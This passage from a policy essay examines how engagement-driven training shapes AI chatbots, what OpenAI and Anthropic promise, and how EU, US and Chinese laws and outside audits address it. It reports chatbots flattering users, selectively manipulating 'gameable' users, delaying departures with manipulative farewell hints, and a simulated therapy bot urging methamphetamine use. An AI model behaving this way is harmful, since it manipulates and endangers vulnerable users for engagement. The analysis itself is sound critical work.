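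This definition fits a propagandist who uses a chatbot to swing an election, but it fits poorly when a company's own A/B tests gradually select for replies that keep people talking. In the second case, nobody is misusing the model, and little may be at stake in any single conversation.

OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that use a small number of examples to check whether its models follow its written rules. Tests like this should catch a chatbot that flatters everyone. They would probably miss one that flatters only the 2% of users who reward it, unless the examples included such users and enough information for the chatbot to recognise them.

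### What the developers promise

Anthropic's policy is more explicit about engagement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the company wants its model to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about ..." is. The model should avoid flattery, and should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who relies on the model for emotional support should hear that support from other people matters too. The test is sensible, but the model has to guess what a person would endorse, and months of conversation with it may have changed what that is.

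OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI also says it won't allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

A rule about an assistant's goals does little to restrain the loop that produced the assistant. Suppose a chatbot ends its replies with teasers because versions that did so won their A/B tests. The chatbot may not be pursuing revenue or any other goal, so it could arguably follow the rule and still use teasers.

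OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes closer to covering this. It describes the rule as a commitment that OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it has treated return visits as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful. The document also covers only the model, not the whole product, so it wouldn't obviously restrict notifications.

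Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update as an example of a model breaking its developer's published rules.

### Can a company afford restraint?

The answer depends largely on whether the loss in usage lasts. YouTube's watch time fell by 0.5% but later recovered. If a limit instead makes a chatbot company lose an extra 1% of its users every month, with no offsetting gain, the company will have about 11% fewer users after a year than it would have had without the limit, and 21% fewer after two. A competitor without the limit may pick up many of them.

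OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives developers who build on its models broad freedom, on the grounds that those with "overly restrictive rules" for their users will be less competitive. That is a fair argument against needless refusals, but the same competition would also hurt a developer whose chatbot declines to flatter people who enjoy flattery. Anthropic faces this pressure too, and its constitution calls Claude central to its commercial success.

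Competition doesn't always reward engagement. A business that pays for a coding agent wants working code, preferably in fewer messages. A subscriber who chats less but still renews pays the same fee and costs less to serve. Choosing not to maximise engagement therefore probably costs companies least in products for work and most in companion apps, where conversation is the product and users are more likely to be lonely.

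OpenAI's record is mixed. It withdrew its most flattering model even though that model had reportedly led people to return more often. But it restored GPT-4o for subscribers after they complained. It retired GPT-4o for good only when few people still chose it and keeping it had become much less valuable.

A company can also quietly lower a minimum standard that it set for itself. Its commitment would be more convincing if it published cases where a version kept more users but the company rejected it as bad for them. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April model is close to such a case, but the public had already noticed the problem by then.

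## What do laws and regulators require, and what can outsiders check?

Few laws restrict the reward that a company trains its AI on or the metric it uses to choose which version to release. Most require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, to protect minors or to avoid particular designs. The main exceptions are a broadly worded Chinese rule on recommendation algorithms and a European case against TikTok, which is still undecided.

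A useful test of these laws is a companion app that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. In the farewell experiments, this hint kept people in the chat for about 80 seconds longer without making them more inclined to quit.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. National authorities can fine a company up to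 €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The ban could still apply if the companion app learned its hint from users' reactions and nobody at the company asked for it. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, the provider needn't have intended the harm either. Training on human feedback is one way a system can pick up manipulative techniques, according to the European Commission's guidelines. The company would have a better defence if the distortion came from outside factors that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, but that would be hard to argue about an app rewarded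 for delaying people.

The company is more likely to avoid the ban because of the harm test. Losing 80 seconds isn't significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that the delays together cause someone significant harm. The simulated therapy chatbot that told a recovering user to take methamphetamine would easily meet the test. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so loneliness alone doesn't clearly qualify.

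### The case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a lower threshold for harm but was written with public platforms in mind. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, but a description such as "what you watch and like" can be true and still reveal little about how much weight each factor gets.

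Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their design, including risks to mental wellbeing, and reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year.

The Commission has used the risk rules against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU (Verfassungsblog, *Just One More Video…*, 2026). In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6%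 of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The Commission's November findings were more unusual because they addressed what the recommender is optimised for. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to people's explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission says the company did not analyse them properly or set up adequate safeguards. TikTok disputes the findings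 and can respond before the Commission decides.

Even a final decision in these terms might leave a gap, because TikTok could remove viewing time from its ranking formula and still use A/B tests to choose the new formula that keeps people watching longest. To close it, the Commission would have to examine how TikTok decides what to release as well as how it ranks videos.

The DSA may not apply to the companion app at all. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, say only that AI companions "may" fall within the scope of the DSA and other existing laws.

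### Two European proposals

The Commission has proposed two laws, neither yet enacted, that would cover the companion app more directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The first, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and assess the risks before release. All but very small companies would also have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the behaviour the proposal is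 meant to prevent.

The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. This could also make it harder for chatbots to single out gameable users, which the chatbot in experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to do mostly from notes about them. The safety exception matters because memory can also protect a child, as in Roeingh's example of a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day.

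The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults too. Its Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would fill a gap in the DSA, whose ban on deceptive design applies only to platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches.

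Consumer law usually protects people's decisions about buying. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a protected decision. The companion's hint could therefore be illegal even if the user never spends anything. The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs, including repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision. A companion that pleads after every goodbye might fall under that item, though a single hint might not.

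Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. It mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. In the public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in.

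The choice of default may matter more than anything else in Article 17. If people use the new off switches as rarely as they used Meta's option to hide "like" counts, the article will change little for most of them.

### State laws in the United States

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this could lead to large damages claims.

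None of this would affect the farewell, because the user knows the companion is an AI and 80 extra seconds won't usually trigger a three-hour reminder.

An earlier version of the bill required chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It also required regular outside audits, with published summaries. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and legislators removed both requirements before passing it. The engagement clause was one of the few American attempts to regulate what a chatbot company optimises. It was also very broad, and could have covered a language-tutoring chatbot that urges students to practise daily.

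New York's law, in force since November 2025, is similar but simpler. It requires a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and a reminder, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that the companion isn't human. It covers both adults and minors, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

### Federal investigations and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can ask companies about things that the state laws don't cover. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm before and after release. These orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

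The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. The agency confirmed the subpoenas in October, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). They reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the documents may reveal little about how either company chooses between versions of its chatbot.

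Lawsuits can uncover more, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The law firm ZwillGen notes that plaintiffs in several cases accuse chatbot companies of fostering dependency or putting engagement before safety. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app's design had contributed to his death.

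Lawsuits over social media have also had difficulty challenging the objectives that systems are built to pursue. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from most liability for publishing other people's content. In November 2023 the federal judge handling hundreds of claims about teenage addiction allowed claims about weak parental controls to proceed, but ruled that Section 230 blocked product claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement. Chatbot companies may find this defence harder to use because their systems write the replies.

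State courts have allowed broader claims. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million, including punitive damages. Such verdicts put pressure on companies but don't establish which metrics they may use.

### China's rules on addiction and dependence

Chinese law comes closest to regulating what an algorithm is optimised for. Article 8 of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbids companies to use models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. The rules also require companies to review their models regularly and to register with the government any algorithms that can influence public opinion.

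In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like interactive AI. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited companion apps from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That prohibition would probably cover a companion that ignores a user's goodbye. The final rules, in force since July 2026, also address emotional dependence.

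A weakness of banning a design goal is that a company can truthfully say it aimed for return visits, not dependence, even if dependence followed. Article 8 seems easier to apply to a closed loop because it concerns what the model induces. But it hasn't stopped ordinary engagement optimisation, and researchers at Douyin and Kuaishou have continued to publish systems trained to bring people back more often.

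### Features and objectives

The main rules differ in how close they come to the objective:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly covers | Does it limit the reward or launch metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Only indirectly |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Platform design and systemic risks | Perhaps, if the TikTok findings stand |
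| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Deceptive interfaces and off switches | Only indirectly |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Emotional dependence in minors | Not expressly |
| California SB 243 | In force | Disclosure, self-harm and breaks for minors | No |
| New York companion law | In force | Disclosure and self-harm | No |
| China's algorithm rules | In force | Models that induce addiction or overspending | Yes, in general terms |

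If a regulator bans one feature, a closed loop can still find a substitute. Suppose the regulator banned the companion's hint. In the farewell experiments, complaining that the user was already leaving also delayed people and barely made them more inclined to quit, so a loop that rewards extra time without losing users might settle on complaints instead. The regulator could ban complaints next, but it would always be reacting to designs already in use. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, attribute manipulative designs to business models driven by engagement, which suggests that new ones will keep appearing.

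Rules on what companies may train their systems to maximise have problems too. If regulators banned training on minutes of use, a company could train on return visits instead, which would often push the system in a similar direction. Engagement data also have good uses. For example, Bing's engineers preferred to measure sessions per user because a metric based on searches had risen when results were bad.

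Regulators could instead require companies to record, for each major release, what the training rewarded, which metrics they used to decide on the launch, the results of guardrail checks and which objections staff overruled. Such a record would have shown that OpenAI released its flattering model in April 2025 based on A/B tests, despite testers' doubts. The DSA already lets regulators order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Most chatbot companies have no clear equivalent duty.

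### Free speech, cost and vagueness

American companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court largely agreed about curated feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". A system trained only to raise engagement might therefore have weaker protection than one that applies editorial standards. However, few real systems are trained only for engagement. Meta's assistant trained on users' heart reactions, for example, was also rewarded for helpfulness and safety.

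Lower courts haven't settled whether chatbot output and personalised feeds are protected speech. The judge in *Garcia* declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors without parental consent, but blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. A duty to keep records of tests would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on particular replies, although companies can also challenge compelled disclosure.

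The second objection is cost. Companies may have to redesign their products, and rules that only large firms can afford to follow may protect those firms from competitors. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per EU resident. But that figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much scrolling the assessors counted as a loss.

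*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued that existing EU law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but says deceptive designs have spread anyway because regulators must prove unfairness case by case. If a design is on a blacklist, regulators don't have to prove that it is unfair.

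Vagueness is the strongest of the three objections. Roeingh asks how a provider can tell when attachment becomes dependency, especially when the harm appears only after months of conversations that seemed harmless. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold towards a lonely teenager who needs kindness. Before California's governor signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill could expose a hotel's friendly AI concierge to lawsuits. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, but a concierge that also chats about a guest's divorce might lose the exemption.

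More precise rules reduce this uncertainty but are easier to get around, as the three-hour reminder shows. One compromise is to combine a broad standard with a list of clear violations that regulators can extend. The Digital Fairness Act does this for deceptive design by letting the Commission add to the blacklist. For dependence, a regulator could publish tests that companies must run before a release, such as simulated goodbyes.

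### How outsiders can audit a system

Outsiders have three main ways to check what a system does: collecting data from its users, creating test accounts and getting data from the company.

Users can donate their data to researchers. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and some chatbots let users download their conversations. Donated data show how a system treats real people, but donors may differ from other users. Only about one in five participants in Zhang and colleagues' first Character.AI survey shared their chat histories. People with the most intimate or troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them.

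Test accounts avoid the privacy problem. De Freitas and colleagues used them to audit companion apps, with 200 goodbyes to each app. If an app used a tactic in 1% of goodbyes, a test of that size would have about an 87% chance of detecting it. But if the app used the tactic only with people who had confided in it for months, tests with new accounts might never detect it.

A/B testing makes test accounts even less reliable. If a company tries a new version on 1% of its users, an auditor with 20 accounts has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of having at least one in the test group. Sending more messages from the same accounts won't help, because each account normally stays in one group. Companies can also close test accounts that break their terms of service.

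Outsiders need the company's own data to answer some questions. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules, which have applied since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. This gives researchers a rare legal way to see the evidence behind a launch, although a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. The Commission also enforces researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access and partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks.

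Personalised chats are harder to audit than public feeds, even with good access. A feed shows many people the same posts, which researchers can collect and compare, while each chatbot reply may be unique and may depend on months of remembered conversations. Feeds also often have an existing alternative that researchers can use for comparison. Gauthier and colleagues could assign people to X's chronological feed because X already offered one, but chatbot companies don't offer a version that wasn't trained on user feedback. The chatbot may also change during the audit, since some companies retrain their systems every few weeks and Cursor can do so every few hours.

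A company could partly solve this problem by giving approved researchers access to frozen copies of the version it released and the previous version. They could then vary the notes about an invented user, as Williams and colleagues did, without reading anyone's private conversations.
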